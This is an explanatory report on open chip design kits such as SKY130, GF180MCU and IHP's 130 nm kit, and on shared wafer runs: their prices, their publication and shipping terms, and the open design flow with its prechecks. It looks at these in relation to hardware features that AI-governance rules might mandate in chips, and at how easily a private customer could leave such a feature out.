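# Open-source chip design kits and shared wafer runs: cheap custom silicon and rules built into hardware

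## Design kits, shared wafers and features required by rule

A process design kit, or PDK, is the set of files an engineer needs to design a chip for one factory's production process. For decades, factories gave these kits only to customers who had signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In 2020 one factory put a kit online under an open licence, and others have followed. Intermediaries also sell small places on shared production runs, so a student or hobbyist can now have a custom chip made on a process from around the turn of the century, at prices that start in the tens of dollars. Most people who order chips this way are teaching, learning or doing research. This matters for AI governance because some proposals for controlling powerful computing hardware would require chips to include a particular safeguard, and someone ordering a custom chip could leave it out.

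### From circuit to die

Designers usually describe a digital circuit in code. Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them, and then works out where each component sits and how the wires run. The resulting layout consists of thousands or millions of flat shapes, mostly rectangles, sorted into layers. A rectangle can become part of a transistor or a strip of metal, depending on its layer. The designer sends the layout, normally as a GDSII file, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other people's designs. Engineers call this handover tapeout.

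The foundry then orders a set of masks, patterned plates that each carry the shapes for one printing step. It coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a mask, washes away part of the film according to the pattern, and etches, implants or deposits material in the gaps. It repeats this with each mask until the transistors and their wiring are complete. Each exposure covers only a small patch, so the machine steps across the wafer, printing the same pattern on each patch. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaged die is a chip.

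In a small order, the masks cost far more than the silicon. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of when custom chips pay for themselves in data centres, puts a mask set at about $105,000 for a 180 nanometre (nm) process and $290,000 for a 130 nm one. A processed wafer cost $790 and $2,950 respectively. These are old estimates, based on design software, public disclosures and interviews, with interpolation where data was missing. Earlier trade articles give higher prices for a 130 nm set, with $600,000 for 32 masks in Electronic Design's *Share and Share Alike Among Wafers* (2007) and $500,000 to $600,000 in Tech Design Forums' *Share and share alike*. Both articles promoted shared runs, which is a reason to quote high prices, and the number of masks also varies with the number of wiring layers. The evidence supports little more precision than "a few hundred thousand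 dollars" for a 130 nm set.

The dies themselves are cheap because a wafer holds so many. With $5,000 as the price of a processed wafer, a University of Cambridge course table arrives at 5,910 working dies of three square millimetres, or about 85 cents apiece. The general relation, in the form that *Mozart* (2025) uses for the economics of specialised chips, is

unit cost = recurring cost per chip + one-time cost ÷ number of chips

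With the $290,000 mask set in the second term, a customer who wants ten chips pays $29,000 per chip for masks. A customer who takes every working die on the Cambridge wafer pays $49 per chip, and one who takes a hundred such wafers pays 49 cents.

Masks are only one of the one-time costs. *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK* puts the cost of designing a production-ready 130 nm chip with commercial tools at about $5 million. Kosier, who wrote the article, is chief technology officer of SkyWater Technology, the foundry whose kit it promotes, so the figure may make the open-source alternative look better than it is. Open kits and free software lower this design cost, while sharing a wafer lowers the cost of the masks.

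### What a design kit contains

Designers need the layout rules in a PDK to draw a layout that the foundry's machines can print. The rules specify how narrow a wire may be, how close two wires may run, and how far a contact must sit from an edge. A program called a design-rule check tests the layout against them. The kit's transistor models are equations and measured parameters that let a simulator predict how a transistor of given dimensions will behave, including at the slow and fast extremes of what the factory produces.

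Standard cells are ready-drawn logic gates that software can place in rows. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) matches each of the 16 possible two-input logic functions to available cells, in order to build a neural network directly from logic gates on SkyWater's 130 nm process. "A and B" needs one cell of 9.5 square micrometres, while "A and not B" needs an inverter and a second gate, which together occupy 13.3 square micrometres. The software company Cadence had published the cell library for the same process, and the designers chose it because it suited their Cadence tools. People other than the foundry can therefore add to a kit after its release.

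Memory needs much denser circuits than ordinary logic, so a kit usually comes with finished memory blocks or with a memory compiler, a program that generates a block of the size the designer specifies. Kits also tend to include the cells that connect a chip to the outside world.

### Secrecy, and the release of 2020

Leading-edge foundries guard their kits because the rules and models reveal what their processes can do. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* gives a less obvious reason. A few vendors dominate commercial design software, and foundries have to support those vendors' formats, so they prefer to support as few tools as possible, and secrecy and the vendors' position reinforced each other. Edwards wrote the paper while working at Efabless, which handled submissions for the first runs on SkyWater's open kit.

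The agreements also put other conditions on customers. *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (Guthaus, Batten and colleagues, 2023) draws on workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation. It describes foundries that release a kit only after a team has committed to manufacture, so the team must choose a process before it can examine one. Some foundries impose a one-year "cooldown period" on a user who wants to move to a competitor's comparable process. Export control on the newest processes has forced some university classes to run two sets of tools, because a student's nationality, visa status or current location determines whether they may use the real kit. These conditions were burdensome, but they meant that a foundry knew who held its kit before any finished design existed.

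Earlier open kits did not provide everything needed to make a chip. FreePDK45, an academic kit, does not correspond to any actual factory. MOSIS, a US service that has pooled chip designs since the early 1980s, offered a partly open kit. Edwards explains that the kit's layout rules were conservative enough to hide the foundries' real limits and that the transistor models stayed under NDA.

SkyWater, based in Minnesota, went further. In mid-2020, it and Google published the kit for its 130 nm process, SKY130. Edwards dates the release to July, while *OpenSerDes* (2021), a paper on a data link designed with the kit, dates it to June. The files contained all the transistor models and the foundry's exact layout rules, including the special ones for compact memory cells. SkyWater had licensed the technology to Google, which released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. *Enabling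 Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022), a report on electronics for particle physics, confirms from the user's side that anyone can download the manuals and model files without an NDA. Kosier adds that no export controls apply, though that is a company's description of its product and not a legal ruling. SkyWater (2020) counted more than 1,700 downloads in the two weeks before 12 November 2020.

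Halfacree reported in *Google, SkyWater Release Production Dev Kit* that the first version had a library of standard cells, but that its memory and input/output parts were unfinished and the automatic design-rule checker was missing. Google and SkyWater described the release as experimental on its repository page, Google's *SkyWater Open Source PDK* (2020). They said it should work for test chips, though they did not guarantee this, and that they did not intend it for production. Customers had already used the underlying manufacturing process, however, to make commercial chips in quantity.

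Edwards argues that a foundry can give away the design kit for an old process because there is little left to protect. He says a competitor could work out most of the information from the machinery, and a community of users can save the foundry money on managing agreements, answering questions and maintaining files. For the same reasons, he expected the newest and most expensive processes to stay closed. If he is right, kits become open only as processes age, so designers will not find an open kit for a leading-edge process.

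SKY130 layouts fit SkyWater's process, and somebody still has to accept the design file and run the wafers. For enforcement, the important change is when the foundry, or an intermediary acting for it, first learns who the customer is. Under an NDA they learned this before design work began, but with an open kit they may not learn it until the customer asks for a place on a run.

### Sharing the masks

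In a multi-project wafer run, or shuttle, an operator collects layouts from many customers, arranges them side by side within the patch that the masks print, and passes the whole to the foundry. Guthaus and colleagues trace the idea to a course that the computer scientist Lynn Conway taught at MIT in 1978, which led to MOSIS. Customers pay mainly for area:

cost per customer = (cost of masks and wafers × share of the area) + handling

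Handling means checking the layout, cutting and packaging the dies, and shipping them.

In an invented example, a mask set costs $200,000 and the operator orders ten wafers at $2,000 each, so the run costs $220,000. Forty customers take equal places, called slots, and each pays $5,500 plus $1,500 for handling, or $7,000 in total. A lone customer would pay $221,500. If one of the forty divides its slot into 100 tiles for 100 small designs, each tile's share of the masks and wafers is $55, or $70 if the handling charge is split too. Tiny Tapeout, a service for beginners and small projects, puts many designs on a single die in this way, according to the *Manufacturing* page of the documentation for the GF180MCU PDK, an open 180 nm kit.

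The price per slot assumes a full run. If only twenty of the forty customers sign up, each slot costs $11,000 before handling, and Guthaus and colleagues note that operators sometimes cancel runs. Each customer also gets only a fortieth of the area on every wafer. Sharing makes a first batch of chips affordable, but a customer who wants very large numbers still has reason to buy a mask set outright.

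### What a rule might require, and who could leave it out

A mandated feature is a function that a rule, such as a statute or an export licence condition, requires a chip to have. One example is a location check, in which the chip replies to timed, cryptographically signed queries from servers at known places, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Another is a circuit that blocks certain operations until it receives a valid approval, which in some proposals is a mathematical proof that the hardware checks.

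Rules of this kind are easiest to enforce when a few companies design the chips that matter, because regulators then know whom to bind. Someone who commissions a chip privately is not one of those companies, and the design kit will not stop them from leaving out a required location check. The kit's layout rules cover things like widths and spacings, which a layout can satisfy without the check.

Cheap access to custom silicon lets someone make a chip without the required feature, but this does not by itself show that the mandate fails. A workaround also needs enough chips, soon enough, with enough computing power to replace the regulated ones. It may need other systems to accept a device that cannot show it has the feature. The design must also get past the shuttle operator and the foundry, who see the customer's order and the layout before anyone makes a mask.

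### Open kit, open design, free run

Google promoted three things together with SKY130, and discussions of "open silicon" often treat them as one. An open PDK is published information about a foundry's process. An open-source design is a particular circuit that its author has published for others to copy. A subsidised run is a production run for which a sponsor pays the customers' share of the cost.

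Any one of them can exist without the others. An engineer can use SKY130 with proprietary software and keep the circuit secret, because the kit's licence does not require anyone to publish what they design with it. The designer of an open-source processor can take it to a foundry whose kit is closed. Subsidies start and end independently of the kits. In *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023), Google described its sponsored runs as a way to let people prove designs made with the kits, and it planned to move the kits to an industry body once the last announced run had finished.

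Free and paid places on a shared wafer differ in who can inspect the designs, which matters for screening. Efabless offered both on SkyWater's process, as Guthaus and colleagues describe. Google's free runs took only fully open-source designs that others could reproduce with open tools, so an outsider could examine a circuit and check what it lacked. Efabless's paid programme, ChipIgnite, guaranteed a place without those conditions. A paying customer might show its layout only to the operator and the foundry, and a regulator who studied the published designs would learn very little about such private ones.

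## Choosing a channel: processes, prices and conditions

Between 2020 and 2023, Google paid to manufacture several hundred chip designs on condition that the designers published them. Those free places are no longer available. As of late 2026, small customers choose among paid services, and some operators let them keep their designs secret.

### The runs that Google paid for

Google launched its Open MPW programme in November 2020, with Efabless collecting the designs and SkyWater making the chips on SKY130. Anyone could enter, and Google covered fabrication, packaging, evaluation boards and shipping. In return, the terms in Efabless' *Make Your Own Chips for Free* required entrants to put the whole project in a public repository under an approved open-source licence, with source files that reproduced the submitted layout. Each design also had to pass automatic checks and fit inside Caravel,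 a ready-made outer chip that supplied power, pins and a small processor.

Entrants filled the first run's 40 slots within 30 days. About 60% of the designs came from software and hardware developers who were not chip specialists, according to SkyWater (2021). The designs included a cryptocurrency miner, a transceiver for amateur satellite radio and several small computers on a chip. Each project owner received four development boards and some loose parts.

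Submissions soon exceeded the available places. By July 2022, Google had manufactured 240 designs on six runs, roughly two-thirds of the more than 364 submissions (Google, 2022). Kosier counts 42 submissions in 2020, 162 in 2021 and 418 in 2022. For the eighth run, 147 designs entered a lottery for 40 places.

Google then extended the offer to GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, GF180MCU. Each run had 40 places, and designs again had to be published and reproducible. Google gave early entrants extra chances of selection. On at least one of these runs, Efabless selected designs by lottery, but Google made a final review and could still reject them.

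Entries for the last free run closed on 11 December 2023. When Google announced that deadline, it had manufactured 360 designs from over 600 submissions, on eight SKY130 runs and a test run at GlobalFoundries. Google gave no explicit reason for stopping, but it called the programme a success, said that handing the kits to an industry body might lead to larger runs with several sponsors, and pointed designers to paid services. While the programme was still going, Efabless had advertised "eight shuttles, 40 slots per shuttle", and Google did pay for eight on SKY130. Google most likely stopped because it had completed the initial runs it had planned to subsidise.

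The subsidy was modest by industry standards. According to Business Wire, Efabless's paid service on the same process started at $9,750 per project in 2021, a price that included 100 or 300 packaged chips, depending on the package. At that price, forty places would cost $390,000 a run. Google may have paid a quite different amount, but the figure suggests roughly what a sponsor would need to spend to bring the free places back.

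Germany's research ministry has also funded a free open-source run, at IHP, a German research institute with its own 130 nm production line. According to Tiny Tapeout's customer FAQ (2025), nobody may sell chips from that run, and designers can only borrow them, for up to two years and within the EU and Switzerland. Google had attached its conditions to the design files and let the finished chips go anywhere.

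### The kits behind the offers

The open kits for SKY130, GF180MCU and IHP's SG13G2 support nearly everything in the comparison below. SG13G2 is a 130 nm process that has both ordinary transistors and very fast silicon-germanium ones, which are useful for radio. IHP also sells SG13CMOS, a cheaper variant without the fast transistors. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) lists 78 standard cells in the IHP kit but only a few memory blocks of fixed size, so a designer who needs an unusual memory has to draw it.

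The difference in density between GF180MCU and SKY130 is larger than you would expect from their node numbers. Tiny Tapeout's engineers expected GF180MCU to fit about half as much logic in a given area as SKY130, so they planned larger tiles.

Google's 2023 announcement also mentions an open kit from Minimal Fab, a Japanese system for making chips in very small quantities. In July 2022 Google and SkyWater promised an open kit for a 90 nm process, SKY90-FD, by the end of that year. None of the six operators compared here lists places on that process, so the promised kit has not yet given small customers access to a process below 130 nm.

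SKY130 also depends on a single company, SkyWater. IonQ, a quantum-computing firm, said on 26 January 2026 that it was acquiring SkyWater for about $1.8 billion, according to slides from Tampere University. A new owner cannot recall the kit, because the Apache licence lets people keep using and copying the files they have. But the owner could raise the price of shared runs or stop taking them, and a SKY130 layout is of little use at another foundry.

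### Six offers compared

Efabless closed in early 2025, and the people who had run the free programme started two of the services that replaced it. Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, both from Efabless, founded ChipFoundry to sell places on SKY130 runs. Tim Ansell, who started the free runs at Google, founded wafer.space in Singapore to sell places on GF180MCU runs. The design-software company Cadence set up its own SKY130 service. Tiny Tapeout sells tiles on other operators' runs, while Europractice, a European service used mainly by universities and smaller companies, sells places at many foundries.

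The table gives standard prices before tax, in the currency of the offer. It includes the year where the latest terms date from 2025. The ChipFoundry entry has dashes because Tiny Tapeout's announcements of the service do not give a price, an area or a rule on publication.

| Offer | Process | Price | Area | Chips | Who may buy | Must the design be public? | Where chips may go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
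| Tiny Tapeout | SKY130, IHP 130 nm, GF180MCU | €50 a tile, €100 a development kit (IHP run, 2025) | One or more tiles; about 1,000 logic cells each planned on GF180MCU | Supplied on development kits | General public | Designs go into public repositories | SKY130 kits worldwide; IHP kits to the EU and Switzerland (2025) |
| wafer.space, Run 3 | GF180MCU | $8,000 full slot, $5,000 half, $3,000 quarter | 20.1, about 10 or 4.9 mm² | 1,000 | Companies, universities, individuals | No | Worldwide (Run 2 terms) |
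| ChipFoundry | SKY130 | – | – | About 100 a slot, from Tiny Tapeout's experience | – | – | Tiny Tapeout ships its SKY130 kits worldwide |
| Cadence | SKY130 | $10,000–12,000 (2025) | Up to 18.6 mm² | 40 | Anyone, for any use | No such condition listed | Offered worldwide |
| IHP open-source runs | SG13CMOS, SG13G2 | €1,000–1,500 per mm²; €2,800 for SG13G2 | 0.8 mm² is the usual minimum | 20 (2025) | Signatories of a participation agreement | Yes, at these prices | Publicly funded run: EU and Switzerland only |
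| Europractice | Many, down to 7 nm | €913 per mm² for GF180MCU, €27,500 for 12 nm | Minimum charge usually covers several mm² | 40 at IHP, 50 at X-FAB | Anyone at standard prices; some schemes for universities only | No general rule | Export-control check on several foundries' runs |

wafer.space's second run, which closed to buyers on 30 June 2026, was slightly cheaper. A full slot cost $7,500 and a half slot $4,500, or $7,000 and $4,000 for early orders, on the terms wafer.space published. The third run adds the quarter slot and raises the standard price of the others by $500. Early buyers again pay $7,000 and $4,000, and $2,000 for a quarter.

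Cadence's service began in May 2025, and Cadence accepted designs for a later run until 16 January 2026. Cadence charges more for a version of the process that includes resistive memory, which keeps its contents without power. Customers may design with commercial or free software, but they must sign a legal agreement and place a purchase order. They must also surround the design with a border containing an identifier from Cadence, so a die from one of these runs can be matched to an order.

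ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if it has sold at least half the slots by two months before the design deadline. Otherwise it moves the customers to the next run. The September 2025 run reached that threshold early, according to Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed*.

### A cheap place or cheap silicon

Tiny Tapeout has the lowest entry price. In 2025, one tile and one development kit on an IHP run cost €175, including €25 for shipping. The service described its IHP prices as similar to those on the old subsidised runs. For SkyWater runs, it sends customers to a price calculator. A tile suits a student who wants to see a design work, but most of the silicon on the board belongs to other projects.

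These tiny designs now far outnumber the ones Google sponsored. Excluding test runs, seven of the runs that Tiny Tapeout closed to customers between March and September 2026 hold 1,395 designs, while Google counted 360 over three years. But a Google slot was far larger. Total area and the number of chips are therefore much better measures of how much unregulated silicon is being made than the number of designs.

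One way to compare the larger offers is to divide the price by the total area of silicon delivered:

price per mm² delivered = price ÷ (number of chips × area of each chip)

A full slot on wafer.space's third run costs $8,000 for 1,000 dies of 20.1 mm², or about 40 cents per square millimetre. Cadence charges $10,000 for 40 dies of up to 18.6 mm², or about $13.40 per square millimetre at the maximum size. At IHP's €1,500 rate, a one-square-millimetre design yields 20 dies, or €75 per square millimetre. Cadence's price per square millimetre is about 34 times wafer.space's, but its SKY130 process is about twice as dense as wafer.space's GF180MCU, which reduces the gap to about 17-fold.

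Both operators supply bare dies, so a buyer must also pay someone to package or mount them. Cadence refers customers to outside packaging firms. wafer.space will mount all 1,000 dies on small circuit boards for another $1,500, and each mounted chip still costs less than $10.

SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* presents the Cadence service as a path for students, researchers and young companies, and 40 dies are plenty for them. Among the operators here, only wafer.space has a standard order that would give a small group enough chips for use beyond a laboratory. That order is 1,000 chips, which according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* is about ten times what Tiny Tapeout receives from SkyWater and IHP runs.

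Its smaller slots cost more per usable square millimetre. The wires that connect a chip to a circuit board attach to a ring of metal pads around the chip's edge, and this ring takes up a larger share of a small die. With the default ring, a full slot leaves 12.92 mm² for the design, at $619 per mm², and a quarter slot leaves 1.73 mm², at $1,734 per mm². A designer who draws a more compact ring, or does without one, can recover much of that space.

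Prices differ between operators even on the same process. Europractice also sells GF180MCU, at €913 per square millimetre, and charges for at least six. A die the size of wafer.space's full slot would cost about €18,400 there, more than twice wafer.space's price. A very small circuit would also cost more at Europractice, where the minimum charge is €5,478, compared with $3,000 for a wafer.space quarter slot.

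### What secrecy costs

IHP gives the clearest price for keeping a design private. An open design on SG13CMOS costs €1,500 per mm², falling to €1,000 once customers on a run have requested more than 150 mm² in total. A customer who will not publish can join the same run at 20% below the regular rate, which comes to €3,600 per mm² in Europractice's 2026 list. Keeping a 10 mm² design private therefore adds €21,000 to the €15,000 price of an open one. Grabinski attributes the 20% discount to sharing wafers with other customers.

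wafer.space charges nothing extra for a closed design. It reports that most customers on its first run chose to publish, and 29 of those designs are available to study, but nobody had to. Cadence accepts commercial work and does not list publication among its requirements.

A customer who wants to hide a circuit therefore has no reason to use IHP. Someone who left out a feature that a rule required could order the chip from an operator that accepts closed designs, at the same price as other customers.

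Shared wafers also make it harder to count finished chips. On its second run, wafer.space offered slot buyers a complete uncut wafer for $2,000. Each wafer carries every customer's design, so one customer can own physical copies of circuits that other people ordered. A record of the dies shipped to each customer would not include those copies.

A Tiny Tapeout customer may be two intermediaries away from the foundry. Tiny Tapeout puts its GF180MCU tiles on wafer.space's runs, and wafer.space sends the combined layout to GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for hundreds of people with whom it has no direct contract. Tiny Tapeout has reserved one of its current runs for the ArtScience Museum in Singapore, with unused tiles going to other buyers two days before the deadline.

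Shipping rules depend more on who paid for the run than on the process. wafer.space offered free worldwide shipping on its second run, with buyers covering insurance and tariffs, and Cadence opens its service to customers in any country. The limits on IHP chips are the strictest in the table and come from a grant agreement. In 2025 Tiny Tapeout also applied them to its paid IHP tiles, though it was exploring looser terms for 2026.

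### What finer processes cost

Europractice's 2026 price list shows what happens to a customer who wants something more modern than the open kits provide. It sells these GlobalFoundries processes by area, with a minimum charge that applies however small the design is:

| GlobalFoundries process | Standard price per mm² | Minimum area charged | Minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm (GF180MCU, open kit) | €913 | 6 mm² | €5,478 |
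| 130 nm BCDlite | €1,760 | 12 mm² | €21,120 |
| 55 nm BCDlite | €5,170 | 9 mm² | €46,530 |
| 28 nm SLPe | €12,430 | 4 mm² | €49,720 |
| 22 nm FDSOI | €17,820 | 4 mm² | €71,280 |
| 12 nm LP+ | €27,500 | 4 mm² | €110,000 |

The BCDlite processes include high-voltage transistors for power electronics, so the rows differ in more than process node. Even so, a square millimetre costs 30 times as much at 12 nm as at 180 nm, and the smallest possible order costs 20 times as much.

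A finer process costs more per unit of area but probably less per transistor. If circuits shrank exactly as the node names suggest, a 12 nm process would fit 225 times as many transistors into the same area as a 180 nm one, and each would cost about a seventh as much. Real circuits shrink less than this, and a finer design takes more work. Still, a group that wants computing power and can afford the minimum charge has good reason to prefer the finer process. The old processes are attractive mainly because the minimum charge is low and the design kit is open.

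Under Europractice's mini@sic scheme, universities and research institutes can buy as little as one square millimetre on GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, for €36,300 at the standard rate. They pay a third more per square millimetre than in the ordinary scheme, but their smallest order costs a third as much as the smallest ordinary one.

Europractice also sells small areas at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry. At standard rates, one square millimetre costs €4,491 at 65 nm, €10,609 at 28 nm and €30,592 at 16 nm. The 65 nm price is lower than the €5,478 minimum for GF180MCU in the same list, although that minimum buys six times the area. A square millimetre at 28 nm costs about as much as a SKY130 slot from Cadence.

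A university department with €11,000 could buy either a large chip on an old process or a very small one on a much newer process, but it would have to sign more agreements to use the newer one. Cost is therefore not the only thing keeping small customers on 130 and 180 nm.

### Agreements for the finer processes

Europractice's 2026 calendar includes TSMC runs down to 7 nm, with six deadlines for 16 nm designs and two for 7 nm. Europractice warns that several TSMC runs are very full and that it may have to keep a waiting list, so customers cannot count on getting a place in a listed run.

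TSMC's kits for these processes are closed, so the customer signs a non-disclosure agreement before design work begins. Memory blocks and other ready-made circuits may need separate licences. Europractice states that anyone using blocks from X-FAB, a foundry that specialises in mixed analogue and digital chips, must complete a licence agreement and purchase orders, and must give notice at least six weeks before the final layout is due. Export declarations are also required.

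A US programme at 28 nm sets much stricter conditions. NW-AI Hub (2026), one of the regional hubs of the government-backed Microelectronics Commons, offers places on a shared TSMC run to US entities only and forbids any shipment or transfer of the chips outside the country. It plans to take about 20 to 25 projects. Each must combine standard transistors with another kind of device or material, and AI hardware has priority. Reviewers assess proposals for technical fit and readiness, and the hub's leadership or executive committee approves the final list. The chosen teams sign further agreements and are expected to report briefly on their results about six months after the wafers arrive.

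The organisers of the 28 nm run therefore know who the designers are and what they plan to build before offering a place, whereas a wafer.space customer can arrive with a finished design. A rule that relies on foundries knowing their customers would have more information to draw on for the finer processes, which could also yield more powerful chips.

### A place on another company's chip

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a well-known hardware designer, had his own processor made at 22 nm without buying a place on a shared run. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes how the processor was included in a chip that the memory company Crossbar was making at TSMC. Huang had no venture capital and says he is not independently wealthy.

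Crossbar was designing a security chip around a proprietary ARM processor, wanted to publish as much of the design as it could, and asked Huang for advice. He agreed on condition that he could add a processor of his choice and sell a version of the chip under his own brand. He promised that if his part failed, Crossbar could turn it off with little effect on power or area. He put five open-source processor cores into space that Crossbar's layout had left empty. A switch selects which processor is active, so one set of masks yields two products that share the same memory and connections.

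The arrangement was cheap because processors take up very little of such a chip, which is mostly memory and circuits that communicate with other devices. Huang puts the processor's share of the Baochip-1x at a couple of per cent. He did not pay for a mask set or a slot. The chip also has its own masks, so he is not limited to the few dozen or few hundred dies that most shared runs provide. When he wrote, hundreds of samples had gone out and a few thousand production chips were due next. He says the supply chain could produce millions if people wanted them.

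Huang could take this route because a company valued his advice and trusted him with its layout. Few people could repeat it, and no operator offers it as a service. Still, it shows that 130 nm is not a firm limit on what an individual can have made. Huang thinks it could take more than a decade before fully open tools and processes can produce chips of this kind at a competitive price, and he chose a partly closed design rather than wait.

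A rule requiring certain features would probably be easier to enforce against such a guest than against a wafer.space customer. The order was in Crossbar's name, and Crossbar had to accept the extra processor before the masks were made. If the law made the company that orders a mask set responsible for everything on it, a host like Crossbar would have to check its guest's circuit or risk breaking the rule.

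## Taking a design from source code to an accepted layout

A customer who has picked a run must send the operator a layout that passes a series of automatic tests. Free software can produce that layout from code with little drawing by hand. The tests check whether a factory can make the layout and whether it matches the designer's circuit, but not whether the chip will do anything useful or contains a feature that a rule requires.

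### One small design from code to layout

*Pure Silicon Demo Coding* (2025) describes making a small circuit for Tiny Tapeout. The circuit draws an animation on a monitor, with stars, a moving checkerboard and scrolling text, and plays music through a single pin. It has no processor or memory block, so it must compute each pixel's colour just as the screen needs it. The designer had two tiles to fill. *PrefixLLM* (2024), a paper on designing adders with a language model, gives a tile size of about 160 by 100 micrometres, so the whole circuit occupies roughly 0.032 mm².

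The designer wrote the circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. Verilog code describes parts that all operate at once. Much of it specifies what each flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, should hold after the next clock tick.

The designer next simulated the circuit with Verilator, a free program that converts Verilog into C++ code reproducing the circuit's behaviour one clock cycle at a time. The simulation ran at about half real speed, so the designer did most of the testing on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be changed by loading a new file. No later step checks whether the animation looks right, so a layout can pass every other test even if the engineer skipped simulation.

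A program called Yosys then turned the Verilog into a netlist of SKY130 standard cells. The lettering and the tune began as large tables of values. Yosys looked for patterns in them and built gates that give the right output for each position. To spell "TT08", for example, the circuit can output a T for any position in the first half of the word, so the second T needs no extra gates. Repetitive data takes up far less silicon than irregular data, so it is hard to predict how much will fit.

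The final version had 3,374 cells, including 293 flip-flops. That is one cell for every 9.5 square micrometres, and the designer reports filling nearly all the available space.

OpenROAD, another free program, handles the physical layout. It marks out the area, lays down power wires, places the cells in rows, builds the branching network that carries the clock, and routes the remaining connections. *blake2s hashing accelerator a solo tapeout journey*, an account by a designer working alone, lists the same stages. Layout of the animation circuit sometimes failed because there were too many cells for the area. At other times the cells fitted but the wires between them did not, and the software could run for more than an hour before failing this way. Its designer ran repeated trials at home and cut features until everything fitted, which left the scrolling text visibly jerky.

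Software then checks the timing. Magic and KLayout, two free layout programs, handle the GDSII file and run the final tests on its shapes. *Silicon Sprint*, a workshop at the American University in Cairo, uses the same tools to turn an encryption circuit into a finished layout. LibreLane, which continues Efabless's OpenLane, runs all these tools in sequence. Tiny Tapeout's templates start the process on GitHub's servers whenever a designer uploads new code, so a beginner does not have to install anything.

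### Why timing can ruin a finished chip

The animation circuit runs at 48 MHz, which leaves 20.8 nanoseconds (ns) between ticks of the clock. In that time a signal must leave one flip-flop, pass through some gates and settle at the next flip-flop. Two conditions must hold for every such path:

longest signal delay + setup time ≤ clock period + clock lag

shortest signal delay ≥ clock lag + hold time

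A flip-flop's input signal must stay steady for the setup time before each clock tick and the hold time after it. OpenLane's *Achieving Timing Closure* defines a setup violation as a signal arriving too late and a hold violation as one arriving too early. Clock lag is how much later the tick reaches the receiving flip-flop than the sending one.

If the tick reaches the receiver 0.5 ns late and the hold time is 0.1 ns, a signal that takes 0.4 ns will overwrite the old value before the receiver has stored it. The clock period appears only in the setup condition, so running a finished chip more slowly can fix a setup violation but not a hold violation, as Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* points out.

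The software can check both conditions properly only after it has routed the wires, because the wires delay signals. AUC's *Module 4* uses pessimistic wire estimates for the setup check and optimistic ones for the hold check, since slow wires cause setup violations and fast ones cause hold violations. Timing analysis doesn't show whether the circuit's function is correct, according to lecture slides from FPGA Ignite.

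### What the layout tests catch

The design-rule check catches wires that may break during manufacture because they are too narrow, or merge because they are too close together. KLayout's *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics* also lists tests for overlap and enclosure. The software reports the location of each violation so the designer can move or redraw the shape.

A layout can obey all of these rules and still contain the wrong circuit, for instance because two wires touch that should be separate. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) comparison checks for such mistakes. Software works out from the shapes which transistors exist and how they are connected, then compares the result with the designer's netlist. Netgen is the usual free program for the comparison.

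Antenna checks find wires that could damage transistors during manufacture. While the factory etches a layer of metal, long wires collect electric charge. If a wire is connected to a transistor's gate but not to anything that can drain the charge, the charge can destroy the thin insulation under the gate. OpenROAD's *Antenna Rule Checker* compares the area of metal with the area of the gate it connects to and reports the wires that put gates at risk. One repair is to route a short stretch of the wire through a higher layer, so that most of the metal stays disconnected from the gate until the factory adds that layer.

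Density checks measure how evenly metal covers the chip. The factory polishes each layer flat, and large differences in coverage make the polishing uneven. Software therefore adds metal shapes with no electrical function, called fill, to the empty areas. The GF180MCU kit has separate KLayout scripts for design rules, antennas and density, according to FOSS EDA Tools' *DRC Documentation*.

### What the operators' prechecks test

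An operator's precheck combines many of these tests with some of its own. ChipFoundry's *cf-precheck*, the software for its SKY130 runs, lists 16:

| Subject | Tests | A failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes (6) | Design rules in Magic; transistor layers and wiring layers in KLayout; alignment to the grid; zero-area cells; invalid paths | The factory may be unable to print the layout correctly |
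| Density (2) | Metal density; minimum clear area | Metal coverage is outside the permitted range |
| Fit with the frame (4) | Changes outside the customer's area; pin settings; output-control connections; power network | The design may damage, or fail to work with, the surrounding chip |
| Names and labels (3) | Name of the top-level cell; forbidden cell names; pin labels that do not lie on drawn shapes | Later software may misread the file |
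| Circuit (1) | Layout-versus-schematic comparison | The layout does not match the designer's netlist |

The frame around the customer's area is Caravel, which Efabless developed for Google's free runs. The older Efabless instructions kept by FOSS EDA Tools set that area at 2,920 by 3,520 micrometres, or about 10.3 mm². To detect changes outside the area, the software compares the layout with a reference copy. Of the two design-rule checks on the whole layout, the one in Magic is off by default.

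Efabless's precheck had 14 tests in August 2023, according to the log in UNIC-CASS's *Running precheck and getting the design ready for tapeout*. Several checked the project's files, including its licence and documentation, because the free runs accepted only published designs. ChipFoundry's list has no such tests. Troubleshooting notes from FOSS EDA Tools show that an early version of the Efabless software also searched project files for words such as "slave" and "whitelist". A design could therefore fail because of a word in its documentation, but no test checked the circuit's purpose.

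IHP rejects layouts that fail a reduced set of its design rules. These *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules* cover the dimensions of each layer, density, connection pads, layers that customers may not use, and the seal ring, a border that protects the edge of the die. Tiny Tapeout's software checks that the designer has filled in basic project information and that the main module is not named "top". It also produces a data sheet and pictures of the layout.

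None of the tests on these lists determines what the circuit is for or whether it includes a mandated feature. LVS compares the layout with a netlist from the same designer, so if the designer leaves a location check out of both, they still match. Omitting a feature takes no special skill and slightly reduces the work, because there is less circuit to write and fit in.

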